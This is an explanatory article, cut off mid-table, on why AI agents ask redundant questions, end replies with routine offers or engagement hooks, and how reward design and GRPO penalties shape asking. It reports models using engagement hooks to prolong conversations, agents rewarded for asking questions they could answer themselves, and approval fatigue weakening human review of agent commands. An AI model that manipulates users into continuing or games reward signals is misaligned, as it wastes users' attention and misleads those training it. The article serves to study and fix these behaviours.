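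*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger pilot in which GPT-5-mini replied to 80 user messages under different instructions. When told to answer directly, it asked a question in 7.5% of replies. When told to ask if needed, it asked in 96.2%, and 41.2% of replies contained a generic question, one that clarifies the task or keeps the conversation going. The team picked most of the messages because a question might plausibly help, so a high rate isn't necessarily a fault. Still, a developer who adds "ask if needed" to a system prompt may get far more questions than they intended.

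Teasers may also have been a side effect of a product goal. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends", and 13 days later it announced the update to reduce teasers. A model could avoid dead ends by finishing every reply with a suggested next step. This explanation is speculation, and OpenAI may have meant refusals.

### What the studies measured

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for nine social behaviours that could harm users, such as flattery or posing as a person. One of them is the engagement hook, a tactic that goes beyond the user's request to prolong the conversation or draw the user back.

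The team started from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A series of increasingly capable models searched it for opening messages that had provoked one of these behaviours. The benchmark contains 322 of those messages and 647 that a model rewrote from other real messages. A judge model checks each reply only for the behaviours the message has provoked before. There are 3,147 checks in total, about 16% of them for hooks. The team released the messages and first results in May 2026 and added four newer models in September.

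Across all nine behaviours, violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3, which is 19 months older. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged hooks in 49.3% of replies. That rate would be lower in everyday use because the team chose messages that tend to provoke the behaviour.

The choice of judge matters even more. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of the same replies. In a check on 20 replies, pairs of human annotators agreed about hooks 95% of the time. Claude agreed with the annotators 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, so the lower figure is probably closer to how people read the rule. Rewording the user's message while keeping its meaning changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate of any behaviour. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the models wrote a new reply each time and replies vary between runs.

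Hooks were also common later in conversations. Huang and colleagues collected conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had no violations but a later one did. Hooks made up 126 of the 273 violations in these conversations. A designer who examines only first replies could miss many hooks.

The main limitation for routine offers is the judge's list of examples, which covers cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, invitations to come back and excessive warmth, but not a plain "Would you like me to…?" after a complete answer. Judges might disagree about whether the general definition includes such a line. *EUDAIMONIA* is therefore better evidence about teasers than about offers.

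The main study by Borah and colleagues has a category that fits better, "engagement maintenance", which covers generic prompts to continue, such as "Would you like me to continue?" The study used GPT-5-mini to sort about 235,000 questions from four public collections. In WildChat, these prompts and requests for context were among the largest groups of questions that didn't invite the user to think further. The models in these collections include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so such prompts predate GPT-5, and no single change to its training can explain all of them.

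The sorting also showed that counting question marks overstates how often the model asks the user something. In WildChat, 32.5% of the apparent questions were part of stories, quizzes, scripts or templates that the model had written on request, and were not addressed to the user.

Borah and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge 230 items. Each item showed a user's message with three possible replies: a direct answer, a clarifying or continuation question, and a question meant to provoke curiosity. People most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often picked the curiosity-provoking question as the one that would make them keep thinking or asking. Rewarding continued conversation would therefore favour a reply that people liked less. This is a reason to be careful about using engagement as a reward, whether or not OpenAI ever did so.

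The result doesn't apply directly to routine offers. Each question replaced the answer instead of following it, and the direct answer always appeared first on the page. People might mind an offer much less once they have what they asked for.

### Permission requests from the model and from the software

An agent's permission requests can come from the model or from the software around it, and a designer has to separate the two before changing anything. The model may write "Shall I delete the old files?" and end its turn. Or it may issue the delete command without asking, and the software holds the command until the user clicks "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default of the second kind, in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for approval of every file it writes and every command it runs in the terminal.

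Training can reduce the permission requests a model writes, but the approval prompts that the software forces depend on a setting. The log usually shows which is which, because only a forced prompt has a tool call behind it. Running the agent in a sandbox with the approval setting off leaves only the model's own requests. If the reward subtracts c for every question and counts forced prompts as questions, the agent loses reward each time it acts and may learn to use its tools less. Users can also end up approving the same action twice, first when the model asks and again when the software does.

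Most of the published numbers concern forced prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported an approval rate of 93%, citing Anthropic's data. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful user would approve about 99% of an agent's commands if 99% were harmless. Testing whether people catch the dangerous ones would settle the question. The software blog Hyrax relays figures from such a test, in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). A classifier, a model that screens commands automatically, blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50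 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command. A user who catches 13.6% of these prevents one for roughly every 7,350 prompts, which take about ten hours to answer at five seconds each. The drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% also means that needless prompts do more than waste time, because they make the user more likely to approve a dangerous command later. If the commands were equally hard to judge throughout the session, a prompt after the fiftieth protects the user less than a third as well as an early one.

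In auto mode, Claude makes the permission decisions while safeguards monitor its actions before they run. The safeguards must let safe commands through as well as block dangerous ones, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, though the company was promoting the feature.

Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code proposes, according to Hyrax. A plan contains decisions the user may have a view on, such as which library to use, and users see it before the work is done. Asking once about the plan is probably more useful than asking forty times about individual commands.

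Less is known about the requests models write themselves. Some may be habit, and some may shift responsibility for a choice to the user. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6.2 to stop only when the scope of the task changes significantly, something concrete blocks the work, the user has to make a decision, or the next step is irreversible or destructive.

### Telling a habit from a real question

A designer's simplest first check is to run the agent on a few hundred varied requests, including some that leave nothing to do, and read only the last sentence of each reply. If "Would you like me to…" appears as often after an answer about the capital of Italy as after an unfinished report, the offer doesn't depend on the request. Wording that changes with the subject is only weak evidence that the agent is really asking, because the same habit can produce both "Would you like a wine pairing?" and "Would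 you like a packing list?" by changing the noun. The requests that leave nothing to do are therefore the most informative.

The designer can also check what a refusal would change by having the simulated user refuse each request. Some users will refuse when asked "Shall I pay $900 for the nonrefundable fare?", and a refusal stops the purchase, but hardly anyone will refuse when asked "Shall I go ahead and check the calendar?" If the agent carries on after a refusal, or can't do what the user originally asked without permission, the request gave the user no real alternative.

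How often users take up an offer is harder to interpret. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 proposals in WildChat in which the assistant suggested how it would proceed:

| User's response | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance | 7.3% |
| Acceptance with limits | 2.0% |
| Implicit acceptance (carried on with the proposed activity) | 41.3% |
| No uptake | 24.3% |
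| Revision or rejection | about 25% |

Searching a log for "yes" would count 7% of proposals as successful, although users went along with about half. Even that half could overstate the proposals' success, because a user who carries on with an activity might have done so anyway. For permission requests, the difference between saying yes and carrying on matters for safety. A user who responds to "Shall I book the 17:40?" by asking about seat prices hasn't agreed to the booking, and an agent that takes this for a yes could spend their money.

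A very high acceptance rate doesn't mean an offer is successful. If 95% of users accept an offer to add the booking to their calendar, the agent should usually just add it. If almost nobody accepts, the agent should stop offering. Users may find an offer useful when the acceptance rate is in between.

### Deleting the closing line

None of these checks shows whether the reward is keeping the habit going. For that, the designer can delete the closing line and score the reply again:

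1. Collect a few hundred replies that end with an offer, and mark whether each request was already finished.
2. Delete the offer and leave every other word alone.
3. Score both versions with the reward model that training uses.
4. Record how often, and by how much, the original scores higher.

The second step is easy to get wrong if a language model does the editing, because it tends to make other improvements too. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for finding out what reward models respond to, has useful wording for the instructions, which tell the editing model to make a minimal change and not to fix mistakes, add facts or rewrite unrelated sentences.

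*DynaCF* (2026) uses a similar test for other surface features, including template-like phrases. It takes a preferred reply and a rejected one, neutralizes the feature in the preferred reply, and measures how much the gap between their scores changes. Because only the preferred reply is edited, this change equals the difference between its original and edited scores. The rejected reply's score shows whether the edit reverses the preference. For example, if a reply scores 2.0 with its offer and 1.4 without it, and the rejected reply scores 1.7, the first reply is preferred only because of the offer. *DynaCF* records the size of the change but not its direction. A designer testing offers needs both, since a reward model could just as easily lower a reply's score for including an offer.

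Deleting a line also shortens the reply, and many reward models favour length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how far reward models lean towards longer answers. Their lean was 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people. So the designer needs another version in which a neutral sentence of the same length, such as a restatement of the result, replaces the offer. These invented numbers show how to read the outcome:

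| Change to the reply | Reward model likes offers | Reward model likes length | Reward model ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the offer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Replace it with a neutral sentence | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Add an offer to a reply without one | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

Reward models differ, so a result for one is weak evidence about another. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" scored highest, and adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score, although the addition was true. The score fell partway through the extra words and then partly recovered, so the designer should compare only the scores of complete replies. A reward model like that one might well penalize a closing offer.

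Nobody seems to have published this test for closing offers, which is surprising given how little work it takes. If removing the offer from responses to finished requests lowers the score, and putting a neutral sentence in its place doesn't restore it, the reward is reinforcing the habit. If the score doesn't change, the reward isn't sustaining the habit, and the designer should look at the system prompt and the worked examples from earlier training.

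If a reward model favors offers, developers can retrain it on the edited replies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used this method on other habits, with pairs of replies that differed in one feature. The lean towards jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%, but the lean towards length fell only to 45.2%. Accuracy on a general test of reward models dropped by about 0.9%. For offers, some pairs should contain a helpful offer, with the reply that keeps it marked as better. Otherwise the reward model may learn to penalize every closing question, even a necessary one such as which flight to book.

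### Why banning phrases may only change the wording

A ban on "would you like me to" removes that phrase but not whatever made the model end with an offer, so the model is likely to use the next most natural wording, such as "If you want, I can…" or "Let me know if…". ChatGPT's endings fit this pattern, if the August 2025 prompt was genuine. They don't prove it, because OpenAI also changed models several times between that prompt and the March 2026 update.

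A training penalty that matches a list of phrases has the same weakness. Suppose an offer earns 0.2 from the reward model and each banned phrase loses 0.5. An offer with one banned phrase then lowers the reward by 0.3, while the same offer in other words still raises it by 0.2. Training will therefore favor the other wording. The count of banned phrases falls to zero, which looks like a success, but the share of replies that end with an offer may barely change. Designers can avoid this mistake by labelling closing lines by what they do rather than by the words they use.

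Bans can also remove questions worth asking. An agent should ask "Would you like me to book the 9:10 or the 17:40?" even though the question contains the forbidden phrase. The wording in OpenAI's guide works better here than a list of phrases because it describes when the model should carry on and when it should stop, though the model still has to recognize those situations.

An instruction can still be a sensible stopgap. After the sycophantic update, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, and started returning users to the earlier model on Monday.

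### Offers worth making

Some offers are useful, because users often don't know what an agent can do and the agent may have found something they missed. In the study by Borah and colleagues, people were most open to follow-up questions when the user wanted advice or was working on something creative or a research idea, and less open when the user wanted an explanation.

Whether an offer is better than silence, or than simply doing the work, depends on how likely the user is to want it and what happens if the agent guesses wrong. Suppose the flight agent could also book a refundable hotel room. Reading an offer takes the user 3 seconds and accepting it takes 5. Asking for a room unprompted takes 20 seconds, and cancelling an unwanted one takes 120. Finding out at midnight that there is no way home costs the equivalent of 600. The average cost to the user, in seconds, is then:

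| Situation | Chance the user wants a room | Say nothing | Offer | Book it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day trip, home by six | 1% | 0.2 | 3 | 119 |
| Flight lands after the last train, and the user hasn't noticed | 60% | 360 | 6 | 48 |
| "Book everything I need for the trip" | 99% | 20 | 8 | 1 |

The offer is the best choice only in the middle row, where the agent knows something the user doesn't and a wrong guess would be a nuisance to undo. "Your flight lands after the last train. Would you like me to book a room?" is a good closing line in that case, but asking about a room after every booking is a routine offer. A reward that scores all closing questions the same way would favor the wrong behavior in at least one of these rows.

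Product design can also make offers less of a burden on the user. In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding agent, that places a suggested next message in the user's text box. The user can accept it with the Tab key, edit it or ignore it, so the agent's reply doesn't need to end with an offer. For questions that need an answer, OpenAI's guide describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. The flight agent could ask about the hotel while it finishes booking the flight, which would be booked even if the user never answered.

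## Asking for information the agent already has

Asking "Which flight would you like?" doesn't help a user who has just typed "book the 17:40". *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models on 74 browser tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email, with simulated users who phrased each request in their own words. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, 24% concerned one the user had left out, and 23% concerned neither.

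The 53% figure probably overstates the waste. Some of these users wanted to approve things before the agent acted, so they may have welcomed some of the questions. Users also stated most of their requirements (about 83% in the sample that people checked), so even an agent that asked at random would usually ask about one of these. A model labeled which requirements counted as stated. Two human annotators agreed with its labels on 85–88% of requirements, but much of that agreement could be chance, since most requirements had the same label.

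Agents don't always ask for information they already have. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) gave nine models a set of structured office tasks. When the instructions were complete, eight of the models asked the user for almost nothing, and the ninth, Astra, requested 0.2 facts per task.

### Four places the answer can be

The agent could have found the answer to a redundant question in one of four places:

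- In the request. The user writes "Book the 17:40 on Friday", and the agent asks which flight to book.
- Earlier in the conversation. The user chose an aisle seat in the third message, and the agent asks about seats again in the twentieth.
- Behind a tool. The user's calendar says "take the 17:40", and the agent asks the user without opening it.
- In a conclusion the agent could draw. The user has meetings until three, which rules out the 9:10, and the agent asks which of the two flights would suit.

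A check for one kind of redundant question can easily miss other kinds. For example, the judge Pu and colleagues use has one flag for repeated questions and another for questions about something the task states. Neither definition clearly covers questions about facts the agent could have looked up or worked out.

### How a reward pays for them

If the bonus for asking is larger than the penalty, the agent gains reward even by asking about facts already stated in the request. A judge that checks only whether questions are sensible won't prevent this, because a question about a stated fact is clear, relevant and easy to answer. In an example from *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a model trained without a redundancy check is given a bug report about a build that fails with exit code 1, and it asks what exit code the build returns.

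Repeats come from scoring each question separately. If a question about the seat earns 0.2, it earns 0.2 again in the twentieth message.

An agent may ask the user for facts it could look up with a tool because training penalizes lookups more than questions. Even when the penalties are equal, asking can earn more reward, because the simulated user knows the right answer and gives it in one sentence, while a calendar search might return forty entries that the agent could misread. Some training also gives the agent no practice at looking for information before asking. In *Asking What Matters*, for example, the model writes all its questions before the coding agent starts work.

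Agents often learn to ask about things they could work out because of how their training tasks are built. If a designer deletes a fact that the rest of the task still implies, the agent earns a reward for asking a redundant question. To catch such cases, Wan and colleagues used an AI checker to test whether each deleted fact could still be inferred. After this and several other checks, they kept 232 of 792 candidate task versions.

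A patient simulated user hides all four kinds of waste. If the agent asks five times about the aisle seat, the simulated user politely confirms it each time, the booking succeeds, and the agent earns the full reward. A real traveller would more likely write "I already told you" or close the window. The repeated answers may even help the agent, because each one puts the fact back at the end of the conversation, where the agent may use it more reliably. In that case, rewarding only success would reinforce asking again.

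### When the agent has the fact but doesn't use it

An agent may also ask again because it failed to use a fact in a long context. The transcript looks the same as one from an agent that earns a bonus for asking, but removing the bonus won't help this agent find the fact, and a penalty for asking may make it guess. The agent needs better training on long conversations, or software that keeps a short list of the user's choices near the end of the context.

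The judge prompt in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, treats forgetting what the user said and repeating what the agent said as separate faults. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a model to label failures in conversations between teams of agents. Before training, 85.1% of the conversations contained repeated steps, but only 9.5% showed a loss of conversation history. If those labels are right, forgetting explains only a small part of the repetition, although "repeated steps" covers much more than questions.

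When an agent repeats itself late in a conversation, the cause may be its training rather than its memory. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained an agent on prewritten dialogues. It asked good questions in the first few turns, then began to repeat itself and continued after the user objected. The team thinks this happened because the conversation had drifted away from anything in the training dialogues. When they added the agent's own conversations to the training data, with penalties for repeating, it repeated itself much less.

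### The filter in *Asking What Matters*

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove some of the information from bug reports for open-source software, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a separate model, Qwen3 8B, to write questions for a simulated user who had the full report.

After training on 3,000 worked examples, the model often asked about details that were already in the report, and it reused stock questions. The team continued with GRPO on 1,000 more reports. Another model, Qwen3 32B, judged each set of questions in four stages:

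1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or recent questions about other reports.
3. Answerability is the share whose answers are in the full report.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the information requested. Error messages have the highest weight and links to outside material the lowest.

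The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that scores below 0.5 for non-redundancy or diversity gets no credit for the later stages. Non-redundancy is scored first because redundant questions would also count as answerable.

The redundancy check has two passes. The judge first tries to answer each question from the incomplete report alone, writing "I don't know" where it can't. For each question it answered, it then decides whether the question was redundant or asked for something the report only partly covers.

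The relevance weights come from a statistical estimate of how strongly each type of information was associated with fixing the bug. They are rough, since the confidence intervals overlap. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about whether reports more often lack error messages or a description of the expected behavior.

The filter is less strict than it looks, because it makes a redundant question lower the reward more than an unanswerable one only when more than half the set is redundant. Suppose a set has four questions, and the user can't answer one of them. If the model replaces that question with an equally relevant redundant one, non-redundancy falls from 1 to 0.75, answerability rises from 0.75 to 1, and the reward doesn't change.

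The team tested the questions on 250 incomplete reports:

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| Worked examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GRPO without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| GRPO without relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GRPO with all four stages | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| None needed (full report) | 41.6% | 0 |

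The trained model leads GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two are about equal. About 37% of each model's questions were answerable, which gives the trained model roughly 1.1 useful answers per report and GPT-5 roughly 1.9. Since the trained model did about as well with fewer useful answers, it seems to have chosen its questions better. It asked about error messages in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. On one report, GPT-5 Nano asked only redundant questions and GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones, while the trained model asked nothing.

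These results are limited evidence about redundancy. The paper tests versions without the answerability and relevance stages, but not one without the redundancy stage, and it doesn't report how many of the trained model's questions were redundant. The best evidence is the training record, in which most sets failed the redundancy stage at first and later passed it, but this evidence is weakened because the same judge supplied the reward. The check also covers only the bug report, so a question about the Python version would pass even if a project file states it.

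### Penalizing repeats

Luo and colleagues' agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, asks a user questions before another agent spends perhaps half an hour researching and writing a report. An acceptable question earns up to 2 points for matching information the agent still needs, and up to 1 for asking only one thing. The team detects repeats with an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. A question counts as a repeat if its similarity to the conversation so far exceeds 0.92. The first repeat loses 4 points instead of earning up to 2, the second loses 8, and the third loses 12.

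The growing penalty may do less than the team intended. All the attempts that GRPO compares follow the same conversation, so any repeat among them gets the same penalty. If only one attempt repeats a question, dividing by the standard deviation cancels most of the difference between losing 4 points and losing 12. The larger penalty also shrinks the differences between the scores of the new questions, which weakens the training signal about which of them was best.

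The simulated user objects to repeats instead of answering them. This practice mattered a great deal, but only in combination with the penalties:

| Training | Score on prewritten dialogues | Precision with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.43 | 36.4% |
| No penalties | 2.43 | 12.7% |
| No practice with the simulated user | 2.43 | 22.9% |

Practice without penalties was worse than no practice. The scores on prewritten dialogues didn't show any of this, so a designer has to test for repeats in live conversations. The penalties also cover irrelevant questions and questions that restate the request, so repeats account for only part of the drop.

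A similarity threshold can mistake different questions for repeats when their wording is close, as with "Would you like an aisle seat on the way out?" and "Would you like an aisle seat on the way back?" It can also miss a repeat that is worded differently, such as "Where do you prefer to sit?" after the first of those questions. To catch questions that merely restate the request, Luo and colleagues use a language model as the judge. In one example, the user asks which area of finance has the most potential, and the agent asks which area the user thinks has the most potential.

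Chen and colleagues avoid most of these problems by using a task in which every fact has a fixed place. A team of agents must choose the best of four options from a table of ratings, and each agent sees only some of the cells. An agent earns up to 2 points for requesting a missing cell, depending on how much a truthful reply would help the team identify the best option. If the cell was in the agent's own briefing, the agent loses 0.10 points. If the agent has already received a report of the rating, it gets only 30% of the credit. It gets no credit for repeating a request that is still waiting for a reply.

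It makes sense here to still give some credit for a rating the agent has already heard. Each listener misses an ordinary message 30% of the time, and teammates sometimes report false ratings, so a second reply can reach someone who missed the first or correct a mistake.

The trained models scored higher than the originals on all seven collaboration tasks outside the training environment. But 85.6% of their conversations still contained repeated steps, about the same as before. Chen and colleagues didn't test the 0.10 penalty separately, so it's unclear whether its effect failed to carry over to ordinary conversation or the penalty was never strong enough to matter.

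### Diagnosing a redundant question

A designer can use the two-pass check from *Asking What Matters* on any agent's log, and then run the agent again to find the cause:

1. Save everything the agent could see just before it asked. Have a separate model answer the question from that context alone, quoting the passage it used, or reply "I don't know". Compare its answer with the true one.
2. If the model can't answer, give it the agent's lookup tools and try again. A correct answer now means that the fact was behind a tool.
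3. Sort the questions it answered from context. A single quotation means that someone had stated the fact, while an answer that combines several passages means that the agent could have worked it out.
4. Move the fact to the last message before the agent usually asks, leave everything else alone, and rerun the task.
5. Compare the ask rates with those on paired tasks that lack the fact, and run each version again with questions switched off.

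The saved context must leave out the user's reply, because otherwise every question will look redundant. In step 4, the designer should move the fact rather than copy it, because copying it would also test whether repeating the fact helps.

The separate model will sometimes guess correctly even when the task lacks the fact. Suppose it correctly answers 92 of 200 logged questions, and its guesses are right 10% of the time when the fact is really missing. If it can answer every redundant question, the number of redundant questions r satisfies r + 0.1 × (200 − r) = 92, so r is 80. The share of redundant questions is then about 40%, rather than the 46% obtained by counting every correct answer.

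The designer then builds 100 sets of tasks in which the user states a choice of flight early in a long conversation, states it just before the booking, or never states it. These invented results show how two agents with the same ask rate can have different problems:

| Measurement | Agent rewarded for asking | Agent that loses the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ask rate, choice never stated | 90% | 90% |
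| Ask rate, choice stated early | 60% | 60% |
| Ask rate, choice stated just before booking | 57% | 8% |
| Right flight with questions off, choice stated early | 96% | 58% |
| Right flight with questions off, choice stated just before booking | 97% | 96% |

The agent rewarded for asking already knows which flight to book when it asks, so the designer should examine the reward or add a filter for redundant questions. The agent that loses track of which flight to book needs help with its context. A penalty large enough to stop this second agent's questions would leave it booking the right flight only 58% of the time.

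Many agents will be somewhere in between. If moving the fact lowered the ask rate from 60% to 35%, the fact's original position would account for about 25 of the 60 percentage points, and the designer would still have to explain the other 35.

It's worth trying an instruction before changing the reward. Deng and colleagues tell their question-writing model not to repeat earlier questions or ask for data that its tools can retrieve. If similar instructions stop most redundant questions, the agent can already recognize them, and retraining may be unnecessary.

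### Reasons to ask again

The answer-from-context check will flag some questions that a careful assistant should ask, for example when a fact in the context may be out of date. If the user chose the 17:40 three weeks ago and has since moved the Friday meeting, the check will still find "17:40" in the conversation and mark the question as redundant. It helps to include dates in the saved context and to let the separate model answer "probably, but this may have changed".

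The context may also contain conflicting facts. If the user's message gives 17:40 and the calendar gives 9:10, the separate model can quote an answer from either one. It should have to report conflicts before it answers. Wan and colleagues count a conflict as a valid reason to ask when nothing in the task shows which statement has authority. Agents currently ask too little in these cases. On the office tasks with one conflict, Astra requested an average of 1.0 facts, while the other eight models requested only 0.3 to 0.7. A broad penalty on questions about stated facts would probably lower those numbers.

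In a voice call, the agent may have misheard the user. *EVA-Bench* allows an agent to ask again when the transcript shows garbled or partial speech, and to read a detail back to the user once to verify it.

Checking is also more valuable before a step the agent can't undo. A 2% chance that the user's choice has changed may not justify a question before booking a refundable fare, but it could before booking a nonrefundable one.

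Some users ask the agent to stop before the final step. Li and colleagues examined 343 failed runs on tasks that change a website, such as sending a job offer. In 138 of them, the agent had correctly stopped because the simulated user wanted a draft, wanted to review it first, or wanted to finish the job personally. The users rated these runs higher than the other failures (3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.25), but the automatic checker counted them as failures because nothing had been sent. A reward based on that checker would train agents to skip reviews that users requested.

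The wording of a question gives some evidence about whether the agent used the information it had. For example, "You said 17:40, but your calendar now says 9:10. Which is right?" shows that the agent found both facts, while "Which flight would you like?" doesn't. But a designer shouldn't exempt every question that quotes a known fact, because the agent could then earn the same bonus by putting "Just to confirm" in front of redundant questions. The exemption should depend on whether the saved context contains a conflict, an old fact, a garbled message, a request for review or an irreversible next step.

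## Agents that stop asking because questions are penalized

Penalizing every question is the obvious way to reduce redundant questions and routine offers. But even a penalty of 0.1 or 0.01 can teach an agent to stop asking altogether, including about things only the user knows. The agent may then never learn during training that better questions would have increased its reward by more than the penalty.

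### How a small penalty can end asking

Agents tend to ask poor questions early in training. Acikgoz and colleagues found that over the first 100–200 training samples, their agent's questions were about ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and often left the ambiguity unresolved. Later questions were longer and more complete. The agent had time to improve because training rewarded good questions without penalizing poor ones.

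A penalty can end this practice too early. Suppose the flight agent guesses the right flight half the time. Early in training it asks "Any other details?", and the reply raises its chance of booking correctly to only 55%. With a penalty of 0.1, asking earns 0.45 on average and guessing earns 0.5, so training makes questions rarer. An agent that asked "The 9:10 or the 17:40?" might be right 95% of the time and earn 0.85 under the same penalty, but this agent gets too little practice to learn to ask such questions. With a starting penalty of 0.03, asking would have earned 0.52, slightly more than guessing.

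Under GRPO, a far smaller penalty can do the same damage, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four of five attempts guess wrongly and earn 0, while the fifth asks a poor question, also books wrongly, and earns −0.01. The attempt that asks scores −2 and each guess scores +0.5. A penalty of 0.4 would produce exactly the same scores. The scores are also the same on a clear task where all five attempts succeed and one of them asks first. A low score is right there, but the agent can carry the lesson over to ambiguous requests, as happened with abstaining in the experiments by Che and colleagues.

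Once questions are rare, most groups contain none. If the agent asks in 2% of attempts, the chance that all five attempts at a task go without a question is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90%. Those groups still teach the agent which guesses were right, but they can't show whether asking would have been better. This table gives the share of groups with no question:

| Ask rate | 5 attempts | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
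|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 4% |
| 2% | 90% | 85% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 94% |

These figures assume the agent is equally likely to ask on every task. An agent that always asks on 2% of tasks and never asks on the rest is worse off, because no group contains both choices.

Some training systems discard groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, then draw new ones. Che and colleagues prove that, for abstaining, this leaves the average push per attempt unchanged. The system runs more attempts for each update. The proof doesn't depend on which action is rare, so it should also hold for asking questions.

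### Silence without a penalty

Agents can also fail to ask when questions are almost free. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables, using a method called CIGAsk. The model first learned from about 1,300 worked dialogues that included clarifying questions, and then trained with a version of GRPO. The basic reward measured how closely the final answer matched the right one. The team tested that reward alone, with a term for informative replies, with a bonus tied to whether the request was ambiguous, and with both:

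| Training | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear | Selectivity | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked dialogues only | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0.581 |
| Outcome reward alone | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 points | 0.683 |
| Outcome and information term | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 points | 0.736 |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 points | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 points | 0.795 |

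The reward for a correct answer should have encouraged questions by itself, since a user's reply often settles which year or expense the request is about, but that reward raised the ask rate on ambiguous requests only to 8.7%. The information term rewards only questions the agent asks, which may be why it added so little to the ask rate. Without the ambiguity bonus, asking carried no fixed penalty, although the settings list a penalty of 0.30 for a malformed question, which may have discouraged some early attempts.

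Most of the increase came from the ambiguity bonus, which also led to a good deal of over-asking. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the 1,952 test requests have the same mix, the full method asked questions on roughly 273 ambiguous requests and 426 clear ones, so around 61% of the requests it questioned were clear. The over-asking seems to depend on the model, because with Gemma-2-9B the same method asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

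Removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In the most common failures, the model wrote a question and then answered it without waiting for the user, or it restated the request instead of asking anything. Counting every marked question as asking would miss both failures.

### What the ambiguity bonus favors

The bonus is 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, 0 for silence on a clear one and −0.3 in the other two cases. If m is the agent's estimate of the chance that a request is ambiguous, the average bonus is:

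asking: 0.3m − 0.3(1 − m) = 0.6m − 0.3

not asking: −0.3m

Asking earns more on average than not asking when 0.9m is greater than 0.3, or when m is above one third. If silence on a clear request also earned 0.3, not asking would average 0.3 − 0.6m and the threshold would be one half. The size of the bonus cancels out in both cases, so a larger bonus strengthens the incentive without moving the threshold.

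Counting the value of the reply lowers the threshold further. If asking improves the answer score by 0.4 on ambiguous requests and does nothing on clear ones, asking is worthwhile once m exceeds about 0.23. Only 16% of requests in the financial dataset are ambiguous, so an agent that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do better never to ask. The same agent would do better to ask every time on AmbigNQ, another dataset in the study, where 79% of requests are ambiguous. An agent can learn from the bonus to ask selectively only once it can partly recognize ambiguity. Until then, the mix of training tasks determines whether the bonus encourages or discourages asking.

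GRPO can also move the threshold for asking from one third back toward one half. All the attempts in a group respond to the same request, so asking scores 0.6 higher than not asking if the request is ambiguous and 0.3 lower if it is clear. If the attempts are otherwise equally good, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives both gaps the same weight, and the threshold returns to one half. If the answers in each group vary a lot in quality, that variation determines the standard deviation, so most of the two-to-one ratio remains and the threshold stays near one third.

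The bonus also cannot get an agent that never asks questions to start asking again. If none of the five attempts at an ambiguous request includes a question, each loses 0.3, so the bonus creates no difference between them. The model trained on worked dialogues must still have asked occasionally when the system sampled varied attempts, or the later stages would have had no questions to reinforce.

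### Experiments that vary the penalty

Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, changed the penalty directly. Their agent talks to a simulated user who has posted health misinformation, and at each turn it either asks a question or gives its final correction. Every question costs c times the number of questions so far, so later questions cost more. With Llama-3.1-8B, they found:

| c | Average turns | Quality of the correction |
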